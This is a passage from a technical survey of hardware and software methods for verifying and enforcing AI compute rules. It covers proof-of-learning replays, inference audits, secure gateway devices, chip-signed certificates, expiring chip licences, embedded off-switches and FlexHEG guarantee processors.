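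If one pass through the data takes 10,000 steps and the verifier replays five segments of 100 steps, it repeats 5% of the steps. Jia and colleagues proposed choosing the segments with the largest changes in the weights, because they expected false records to contain unusually large jumps.

### Tying the records to the chips

A regulator also needs to know that the records describe what particular chips did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme to connect the two:

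1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The hash stays in protected storage on the chip or goes, signed, to a server the verifier trusts. The developer stores the weights themselves.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, consisting of the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints, and gives the verifier hashes of it.
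3. Inspectors pick chips at random from an ownership registry, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer supplies the transcript that led to each hash. Segments are replayed on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.
5. Programs on the same cluster check whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too much compute or forbidden data. The verifier learns the result without seeing the data or weights.

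The timing in the first step has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just beforehand.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and uses 314 of them for a year to take a secret run 10^25 FLOP past a legal limit. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one in a 30-day period is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of holding incriminating evidence:

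314/100,000 × 0.95 ≈ 0.003.

About 771 inspections over the year would give a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit estimated that a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Epoch AI's more recent count of 20.2 million chips would roughly double both figures if those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

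The firmware is a bigger obstacle than the number of inspectors. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to recognise AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer lets the verifier monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and estimates that the technology is one to five years away.

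### Why an honest replay differs

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

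AI chips usually keep more precise running totals, but they add very long lists of numbers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order specific to that hardware. Different chips can also produce different random numbers from the same starting seed. Even the same hardware can give different results if its low-level schedule changes, according to *Hawkeye* (2026).

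Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences can grow. Proof-of-learning therefore needs the tolerance δ. If δ is too small, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too large, a dishonest developer can pass with false work.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that nobody can yet set δ optimally, because nobody has a precise model of how this noise affects training. They showed that someone with only a finished model could forge records that passed the original checks, using less computation than honest training. Passing those checks therefore does not prove that the prover trained the model.

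A regulator faces an even stronger opponent, because a dishonest developer has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the training itself cost. Shavit left finding a secure method for this case as an open problem. He suggested that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, and that developers commit to their settings and data before training starts, so that they cannot tailor the data to snapshots that do not exist yet. But it is not obvious how developers could commit to their data in advance for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of that data during training.

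### Replays that match exactly

If the verifier can reproduce every rounding, δ can be zero. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, did this for fine-tuning, in a setting where a customer wants to check the work of a hired provider. They made the GPU calculate in a fixed order and saved everything that affects the next step, including the state of the random-number generator. The provider hashes a record of each step and commits to the whole set before the auditor draws a sample.

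Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on matching GPUs and software, and every result was identical to the original, bit for bit. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. A separate simulation of the audit produced no false alarms in 15,000 honest trials.

Xia and colleagues also planted three faults in a 100-step run and had the auditor check ten random steps. The auditor accepted seven and rejected the eighth, for which the provider had reported no change in the weights but the replay showed one. Targeted checks caught the other two faults. The random audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Sampling saved less time than the number of steps suggests because each replay has to start from an earlier checkpoint and the auditor repeated some steps.

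The fixed order and the record-keeping made the provider's training of a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, with a greater slowdown for longer texts. The verifier also needs the same type of GPU as the provider, which is a problem if the verifier distrusts the manufacturer.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, removed that restriction. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result. On 48 H100s, training ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard optimised software. At that rate, the 29-day run in the earlier example would take almost five months. This speed depended on 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, the reproducible version was about 12 times slower than the standard one on a single server.

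A verifier could instead imitate the developer's hardware. Xia and colleagues report that *Hawkeye* reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This would avoid the slowdown for the developer, but matrix multiplication is only one part of a training step.

Exact replay shows whether a checked step is genuine, but the verifier still has to choose which steps to check. If a 200-step run contains one false step, ten random checks have a 5% chance of including it. The chance of including at least one false step rises to 41% if the run contains ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve on random selection by concentrating checks on steps where the model's reported error or the size of the weight change looked unusual.

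Targeting unusual-looking training steps helped when Xia and colleagues had secretly quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, targeted audits took 49% and 67% less time than random audits designed to have the same chance of picking a false step. When the fault was a skipped update, none of the unusual-looking steps were false, and the targeted audit took 38% longer than the random one. Xia and colleagues also used their knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor could not do. An auditor who does not know what form the cheating takes should still include a large random sample.

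Some violations are so small that checking a modest sample won't reveal them. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough to insert a backdoor. They propose having many independent volunteers check individual steps until they have covered the whole run. That works for a model whose data is public, but a company with secret data would need a trusted cluster large enough to check the whole run.

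### Replaying a model's answers

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, has the same rounding problem. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked its most likely token.

Normally a model also makes random choices, which would make replay hopeless if the verifier could not repeat them. Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and verifier share the seed that generates this randomness. For each possible next token i, the software adds random noise to the model's score:

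zᵢ = scoreᵢ + T × noiseᵢ,

where T is the temperature, a setting for how random the answers should be. It then picks the token with the highest z. The verifier feeds the finished answer into its own copy of the model, recalculates z at each position, and measures how far the provider's token falls below its own first choice.

Suppose the verifier computes a score of 2.1 for "yes" and 1.9 for "no". The difference between its highest score and its score for the provider's answer is zero if the provider answered "yes" and 0.2 if it answered "no". Rounding can reverse a near tie, but it should rarely reverse a gap that large. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with that from trusted machines.

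More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could detect a provider that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits to save money, with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A variant in which the provider also sends short fingerprints of the model's activations needed only two tokens. Checking is faster than generating because the verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

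The results were weaker when Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU, the A100 and H200, as honest. This widened the range of acceptable variation, which could mask small deviations. With the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method still caught large changes but had trouble detecting a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

| Method | Work checked | Match on honest work | Verifier's hardware | Cost to the developer or provider |
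|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayAudit | Fine-tuning | Exact in all 2,100 steps tested | Same type of GPU | 13–50% more time for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| OPEN-1B | Training from scratch | Exact by design | Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors | About 5 times slower on 48 GPUs |
| DiFR, tokens only | Answers | Over 98% of tokens | Several types, with some loss of sensitivity | None |

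DiFR requires much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier needs the weights. For a secret model, the replay would have to run in an enclave or on a trusted cluster.

### Hashing everything that leaves the building

A developer could pass all these checks and still use some of its chips for work it never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a Secure Gateway Device on every connection between the data centre and the outside world, because secret work is of little use if its results cannot leave. The design is for data centres that answer customers' requests to language models.

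The device first removes places where the developer could hide a message. The sender can fill in some header fields of internet packets freely, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers. The gaps between packets can also carry information, so the device sends packets on a fixed schedule. It also hashes the packets' contents and gives the verifier only the hashes, while the developer stores the original data.

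Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. For each one, the developer sends the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility, which reruns the model and rebuilds the traffic. If the new hash is the same as the original, the traffic came from the declared work. One hash can cover several answers. For example, if each hash covers 150 packets and two answers take 120 and 70 packets, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 packets of the second. The developer therefore has to keep an index of which answers went into which hash.

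### How each side watches the other

The device handles the developer's secrets and produces the verifier's evidence, so neither side would accept a device that the other had built. Inspecting a shared device might not help much, because a capable state could hide a flaw in its chips. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side supplies some of the components and watches the other's with passive optical splitters.

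A splitter sends part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre. It has no processor or software to corrupt, and an optical isolator lets light travel in only one direction, so someone watching the copy cannot alter the original signal.

The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. The developer worries that this processor will send out company secrets along with the hashes, so a splitter gives the developer a copy of everything on the verifier's line. The developer knows what traffic went through and can calculate the same hashes itself, so it would notice any extra data.

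The verifier's processor could still send information through the timing of the hashes, so the hashes pass through a second component, supplied by the developer, that evens out the timing. Another splitter after that component lets the verifier confirm that the developer has not changed the hashes.

The random numbers for the packet headers need similar care, because whoever chose them could hide a message in them. Each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers and combine them bitwise. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random, and both sides can check through their splitters that the device used the combined number.

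### Checks, storage and cost

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of the records. As in the earlier sampling examples, the number of challenges needed does not depend on how much traffic the data centre handles.

They estimated the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. In the most wasteful case, every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, and the device hashes each packet separately.

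| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Tokens sent | 6.3 × 10^15 |
| Original data, stored by the developer | 1,260 petabytes |
| Hashes, stored by the verifier | 200 petabytes |
| Hard drives for the original data | About €22.5 million |

The drives would cost about €225 per GPU, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Compressing the data and hashing packets in groups could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. Grouping also protects the developer's secrets, because a verifier could identify a single hashed token by trying all 200,000 or so possibilities, but could not work out the contents of 100 packets hashed together this way.

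Nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a prototype to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. That estimate is plausible because banks, stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components. Guarding a real data centre and paying experts to attack the system would cost extra.

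### What the gateway leaves open

The design assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. But an employee could carry out a hard drive, and equipment inside could signal by radio or through the power lines. Someone therefore has to monitor the building physically, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. This is similar to stopping an insider from leaking secrets, except that the insider in this case is the building's owner.

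Some information could also leave in the model's answers. Replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, and a developer could hide data within that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity would produce 400 million tokens a second, so the leak could reach

400,000,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

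That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes that the developer controls every answer, but it shows that exact replay matters for the second claim as well as the first. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software that makes inference exactly repeatable for its V4 model, supposedly with minimal slowdown. If the same is possible on other companies' systems, the largest known leak could become much smaller.

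Even a perfect gateway would not prevent secret work inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough samples pass verification, the developer would not have had the time or spare computing power for anything else. This argument is convincing only if the cluster is known to be busy. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-class chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year with less than 1% of their capacity, and a developer could easily have that much to spare without falsifying any answers.

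Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computation the chips did, then comparing the total with the declared work. The comparison would have to be very precise to detect a 1% discrepancy, and they list the modelling it requires as an open problem. The gateway would still make it hard to use a secretly trained model, because that model's answers to customers would not match a replay of the declared model. The gateway would be less effective against work with a very short result, such as a yes-or-no answer to a military question.

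Like the other methods here, the gateway also works only at data centres the verifier knows about.

### Certificates signed by the chips

Baker and colleagues describe a way to get the evidence from inside the chips, using hardware-backed workload certificates, in which a chip signs a statement about how it produced a result. One certificate could record that a model came from particular code and data, another that a reply came from a particular model and prompt, and a third the model's score in a safety test. The verifier could then trace the steps from the training data to the finished product without rerunning any of them.

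This goes well beyond today's attestation reports, which identify a GPU's firmware but not its work. A limited open-source version has existed since 2023. It is harder to make the certificates complete, so that a developer cannot delete one or run a job without producing one. Baker and colleagues would use secure boot so that the chip runs only system software that certifies every job. That software would also have to recognise model weights and data in memory even if the developer had disguised them, a problem that remains unsolved.

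| | Secure Gateway Device | Workload certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Traffic entering and leaving the data centre | The chips that did the work |
| What the verifier has to trust | Its own components, the splitters and the guards on the building | The chips' design, manufacture and secret keys |
| Use with existing chips | Yes | Only if their security features are strong enough |
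| Readiness | Complete design, no working device | Limited version available, complete record unsolved |
| Main gap | Work whose results are tiny or leave by another route | Disguised work and compromised chips |

For a regulator that trusts the chip maker, certificates would be the better evidence if they worked, because they describe the computation directly. In an agreement between the United States and China, they would require China to trust an American chip maker, as Nvidia's attestation does. A flaw built into the hardware may also be impossible to repair, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The gateway avoids both problems because it can be added to an existing data centre and each side can use its own parts. It looks like the more realistic option for rival states in the next few years, but they would have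 to accept foreign monitors around some of their most sensitive buildings.

Unlike a gateway, certificates could also help stop chips used to break the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest combining them with expiring licences, which would not be renewed if a chip's certificates showed a violation.

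## Chips that limit their own use

A chip with an expiring licence slows down or stops by itself if it receives no new permission, so enforcement does not depend on an inspector or even a network connection. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such limits into AI hardware.

| Design | Rule it could enforce | Change to the hardware | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence in firmware | Who may run a chip, and for how long | New firmware on a chip with secure boot and protected memory | Detailed design |
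| Embedded off-switches | The same rule, against stronger attackers | Thousands of small circuits in a new chip | Detailed design |
| Fixed set | How many chips can exchange data quickly | Limits or encryption on the links between chips | Concept |
| FlexHEG | Rules about the work itself, such as a cap on training compute | A second processor and a protective enclosure | Partial prototypes |

In April 2026, Ansari rated the fixed set as speculative and the other three designs as needing research and development.

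### A permission that runs out

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a licence system that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through a firmware update. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the chip's basic time steps. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

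1. The owner sends the chip's identifier to the regulator, which signs a licence for that chip.
2. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has used before.
3. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops computing and looks for another licence.

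The permanent record prevents an owner from using a licence twice, but it needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Chips have a little of this memory, made of microscopic fuses that blow only once, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If each licence uses one bit and a chip has 50 spare bits for five years of use, each licence must last more than five weeks. The chip could therefore keep running for that long after a regulator stopped issuing licences.

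Challenge-response avoids this limit because the regulator signs an allowance that is valid only for a fresh random number from the chip. The owner has to get a new signed allowance after every restart, but can carry the number and the allowance by hand if the chip is offline.

Ansari describes a version from the American research organisation RAND in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay. At 1%, the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would need about eight years for its 29-day training run. The limit is less effective against a very large owner, because a million chips with expired licences would still have the raw speed of 10,000 licensed ones.

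Petrie's firmware needs a chip that rejects unsigned firmware, rejects versions older than a set minimum, and has some memory that is hard to modify. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all of these. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months. He thought it would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. Two years later, Ansari still cited a review that had found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

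A licensed chip will run any workload because it does not check what it is computing. A regulator can make renewal depend on other evidence, such as an inspection, but the licence restricts only who may use the chip and for how long.

A single flawed firmware version can also undermine the system if the manufacturer has signed it, because owners can keep using it on any chip whose minimum version hasn't been raised. Chips already sold are a particular problem because their owners would have to install the update that restricts them. Petrie suggests tying warranties and future purchases to the update, and checking by attestation that the owner has installed it. Owners could also save up licences and keep running their chips after the regulator stops issuing them, so the regulator should ask for proof that the last licence is used up before signing the next.

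### Thousands of switches on one chip

When firmware enforces a chip's license, an attacker who defeats one check unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks, called "security blocks", into the silicon. Each block has its own random-number generator, signature checker and counter, and controls a small circuit the chip needs to work, such as one that adds numbers or sends data down one of two paths.

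The counter starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A valid licence raises it, and each operation lowers it by one. When it returns to zero, the block stops its piece of logic and the chip's calculations go wrong.

Most of a block consists of the signature checker, which takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the total is

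10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the chip.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the logic beside them. The blocks need only a public key to check a signature, so they hold no secret worth stealing. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and treats resisting a state as a more ambitious goal.

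The random numbers have 128 bits, so repeats are extremely unlikely. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, the chance that a new number matched any earlier one would be about 10^−25. At that rate, the authority would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. A group of servers could do this, but the signing key would be in constant use, which would make it harder to guard than a key kept offline.

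Thousands of blocks give no protection against a weakness they all share. A stolen signing key or a mathematical advance that broke the signature method would unlock every block. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block. One kind uses no cryptography and shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority. For each monthly licence, the block requires 50 of these bits, chosen at random. About 100 licences over the chip's life would reveal at most half of the secret. Someone who had kept every licence would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits, which leaves about 34 million (2^25) possibilities. With a one-second delay for each guess, trying them all would take about a year.

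Designers would also have to ensure that no useful route through the chip bypasses the blocks. Manufacturing looks feasible because Petrie's design uses standard circuit components and chip companies routinely add circuits designed by others. But an update cannot add the blocks to existing chips, and nobody has published a test of a chip that contains them.

### Counting what a chip has done

A licence measured in clock cycles mostly limits how long a chip can run. Rules such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP depend on the number of calculations, so enforcing them requires a different meter.

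The performance counters already on Nvidia's H100 track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic on the chip's links. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to build a meter but also the easiest to cheat, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging.

| Meter | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clock-cycle meter in firmware | Running time | Cannot distinguish light use from heavy use |
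| Existing performance counters | Operations, traffic and power on one chip | Built for debugging, not for resisting the owner |
| Counters in embedded blocks | Operations that pass through each block | Need a new chip |
| FlexHEG's guarantee processor | Operations and data across a group of chips | Still in development |

A trustworthy count of operations would expose the developer in the earlier example, who reports 30% utilisation instead of 40%. A clock-cycle meter could show the same total at both utilisation levels. The operation counter would also have to record the number format, because many thresholds and chip ratings treat 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic differently.

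To add up the work in a whole training run, a verifier also has to know which chips took part and avoid counting the same work twice. The guarantee processor is meant to make this possible, since it also records how the chips exchange data.

Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic rules, where providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between states. That division is sensible because states have a stronger motive to tamper with their own chips.

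### Limiting how many chips can work together

A regulator may want to prevent large training runs without restricting what people do on a few chips. RAND's "fixed set" would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with an authorised group of chips, often called a pod. Its links to all other chips would be slow. BIS once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second (GB/s) outside the pod, compared with the 900 GB/s that an H100's NVLink connection carries inside a server.

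Encryption can limit which chips exchange usable data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a scheme in which the owner first declares which chips will communicate. A security processor beside each chip submits the list to an outside authority for approval and gets the partners' public keys from that authority. The processor then creates a key to encrypt the chip's outgoing data and sends that key only to the approved partners. Other chips might receive the data but could not read it.

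Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. For all of an H100's NVLink traffic, compared with its peak speed of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, that comes to

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

of the chip's computing power. Dedicated circuits could reduce the slowdown. Encrypting only the traffic that leaves the server would take about 0.5%.

The H100's fast links already connect chips in groups, but no chip enforces a government limit on which chips may join a group. Restricting each chip's fast links to a fixed set of chips, or pod, would also not stop dangerous models that are small enough to train inside one pod. The restriction's most serious weakness is that large training runs may no longer need fast links between pods.

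### Training over slow connections

When ordinary training is spread over several sites, each site processes its own data and exchanges results with the others after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take about 5,000 years over typical home connections. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before exchanging a compressed summary of what changed.

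The table lists three models that developers trained over the internet. The compute figures come from the 6 × P × D formula.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 groups, usually of eight B200s |
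| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe their run as the largest of its kind. Each group of chips trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then calculated how far its weights had moved. From every 4,096 changes it kept the 64 largest and rounded each to 2 bits. The rest went into a running total for later rounds. Each change also needed 12 bits to record its position, so a group's summary came to about

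72 billion × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 16 billion bits, or 2 GB.

That is about 1/146 of the size of the uncompressed changes.

Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds over connections with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second, and that the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile, because with 20 groups, each has to download about 37 GB from the others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. Finishing in 70 seconds would require about 0.5 GB/s. At either speed, a whole group of eight chips stays below the proposed limit of 1 GB/s. Even with ten-minute exchanges, the chips would be computing two-thirds of the time.

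*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives further evidence that distance between chips slows training less than it used to. In one experiment, training on chips in separate places was about as fast as training on chips in one place. With ordinary methods, separating the chips made training more than 10 to 20 times slower.

The finished Covenant model scored 67.1% on a general-knowledge exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 of similar size. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and data and training methods have improved since then, so the result does not show that slow links cost nothing. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, so that the same result needed 1.5 times as much. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, n groups need

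1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much computation as a single cluster. The 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would form 1,250 pods of eight, for a penalty of about 4, or 78 pods of 128, for a penalty of about 2.3. Its 29-day run would take almost four months with the small pods and a little over two months with the large ones. This is a rough extrapolation from eight groups, but it suggests that a fixed set with a 1 GB/s limit would delay a determined developer without stopping it.

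Small pods also have little memory. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so eight H100s with 80 GB each can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. A larger model has to be split across pods, which then exchange data much more often. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, shows that this can work over the internet. Its 8.6-billion-parameter model trained at 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster, but nobody has shown the same for a frontier model.

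Epoch AI is sceptical that internet training will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies will struggle to gather enough chips. In December 2025, the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from large companies that link their own data centres. The distinction matters for the fixed set because a company or state with a thousand authorised pods already has the chips. It would only have to overcome the slow connections, and Epoch AI expects that to be possible.

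A much lower limit would be harder to work around. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests pods of 128 chips with enough outside bandwidth for a model's written answers but too little for training. If each chip produces 2,000 four-byte tokens a second, the pod needs about 1 megabyte a second, a thousandth of the BIS figure. At that speed, downloading one round of Covenant's updates would take about ten hours. Developers could exchange updates less often or compress them further, but that would reduce the model's quality further.

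Such a low limit suits a data centre that only answers text requests. Video and long documents would need more bandwidth, and scientific computing might become impossible. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would block frontier training without affecting other large jobs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that rules must be designed to detect and prevent secret distributed training. Requiring owners to register clusters above a certain total speed or memory would help, because the requirement would apply regardless of connection speed.

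### A processor that checks the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) could let a regulator set rules about the work a chip does. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed sealing an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a small secure processor, called the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read, block or encrypt them.

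A cap on training compute could work as follows:

1. The developer declares which chips will take part in a run and what they will compute.
2. The guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, so that they know which chips are connected.
3. Each processor monitors the data and instructions sent to its chip and repeats a sample of the calculations to check them.
4. The processors add up the operations for the whole run. If the total stays under the cap, they sign a certificate. If it is about to exceed the cap, they can block further data.

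The group total matters because a single chip in a huge training run appears only to be multiplying ordinary matrices. The guarantee processor can be small because it repeats only a sample of the chip's work. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main processing blocks, so Petrie and Aarne calculate that a processor with about 1/192 of the GPU's computing power could check one block at a time.

Other possible rules include a limit on the amount of training data, a required safety test during large runs, and encryption that lets model weights run only on other FlexHEG devices. The developer would need to share only the certificate, not its data.

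Building the processor into a new AI chip would give it the best access to the chip's work, but Petrie and Aarne also consider adding it to existing servers. One promising place is the network card, which handles traffic between servers and can read a GPU's memory. Amazon already uses its own cards for security, but large cloud companies would have to replace network systems they have spent years developing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with strong political support.

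Developers have built parts of the system, including a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements. Petrie and colleagues described work on a demonstration unit made from ordinary components for under $5,000, which was not intended to meet all the security requirements. A hardware laboratory at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expected to release its first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow. None of these is a complete device that has survived a serious attack.

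The guarantee processor can fail by misclassifying a workload as well as by losing control of the chip. If developers run unmodified software, the processor has to infer from code and usage patterns whether the work complies, and a dishonest developer can try to disguise a violation. Requiring developers to declare every calculation makes the check more reliable but research more cumbersome. A false alarm could also interrupt a compliant training run.

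Ansari worries mainly that one processor guards the whole chip, so an attacker who controls it can escape every rule. The attacker might also use its keys to read or forge data from the chips it communicates with. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic goes through such a processor.

### The dispute over remote disablement

Supporters of licences want enforcement to continue after a sale. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Licences could make smuggled or stolen chips nearly useless, and a regulator that discovered a dangerous capability could stop renewing licences more widely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips switch off or limit themselves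 in unauthorised places, to reduce the number of working smuggled chips rather than to replace export controls.

Manufacturers might gain sales in return. Petrie suggests that a government could allow exports of licensed chips to customers it would otherwise refuse. CNAS (2024), another American think tank, recommended that the Commerce Department define security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. The exemption is a more concrete incentive than a general promise of trust, but it depends on later governments keeping it.

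Nvidia has publicly objected to kill switches, arguing that hackers could use them too. This objection applies less directly to licences than to a hidden remote switch, because nobody can turn off a licensed chip by sending it a message. But an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would still disable all the chips once their allowances ran out. Nvidia has restricted its own products before, by limiting their use for cryptocurrency mining, but those limits did not make customers depend on an outside authority's continuing approval.

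Ordinary failures could also stop honest users. If licences last only a day, a one-day fault in the licensing service could stop every chip. Week-long licences reduce that risk, but they let a chip run for up to a week after a regulator refuses to renew, long enough for about a quarter of the 29-day training run. Petrie recommends licences that last several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup. Embedded off-switches would make power cuts more disruptive, because their counters restart at zero and every block would need a new licence. A data centre with 10,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would need 100 million licences before it could resume work.

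A thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licences. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage, and requiring several signatures would make theft harder. If k of n key holders must sign, a thief needs k keys, but n − k + 1 holders can stop the chips by refusing to sign. For example, if three of five governments must sign, a thief needs three keys, and three governments can stop the chips. If all five must sign, the thief needs every key, but any one government can shut down everyone's chips.

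Ansari considers this power over other countries' computers the main objection to remote disablement, and expects many states to find it unacceptable. A hospital or ministry that bought licensed American chips could lose the use of them in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. Approval by several governments helps only if the buyer trusts enough of them. China would gain little protection from a three-of-five rule if the United States and two allies held three of the keys and could withhold their signatures together.

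Requiring governments to agree unanimously on changes to FlexHEG rules protects each of them from the others, because the old rule can stay in force if they fail to agree. But Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips should stop working unless they install an approved update regularly, perhaps every three months. A government could then stop other countries' chips by blocking the next update. To prevent this, they would let every chip return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as only a limit on cluster size. The owner would keep a working chip but might no longer be able to do large training runs.

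Ansari found no prototype in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts. Designers would still have to decide who holds the keys and what happens when one government does not answer.

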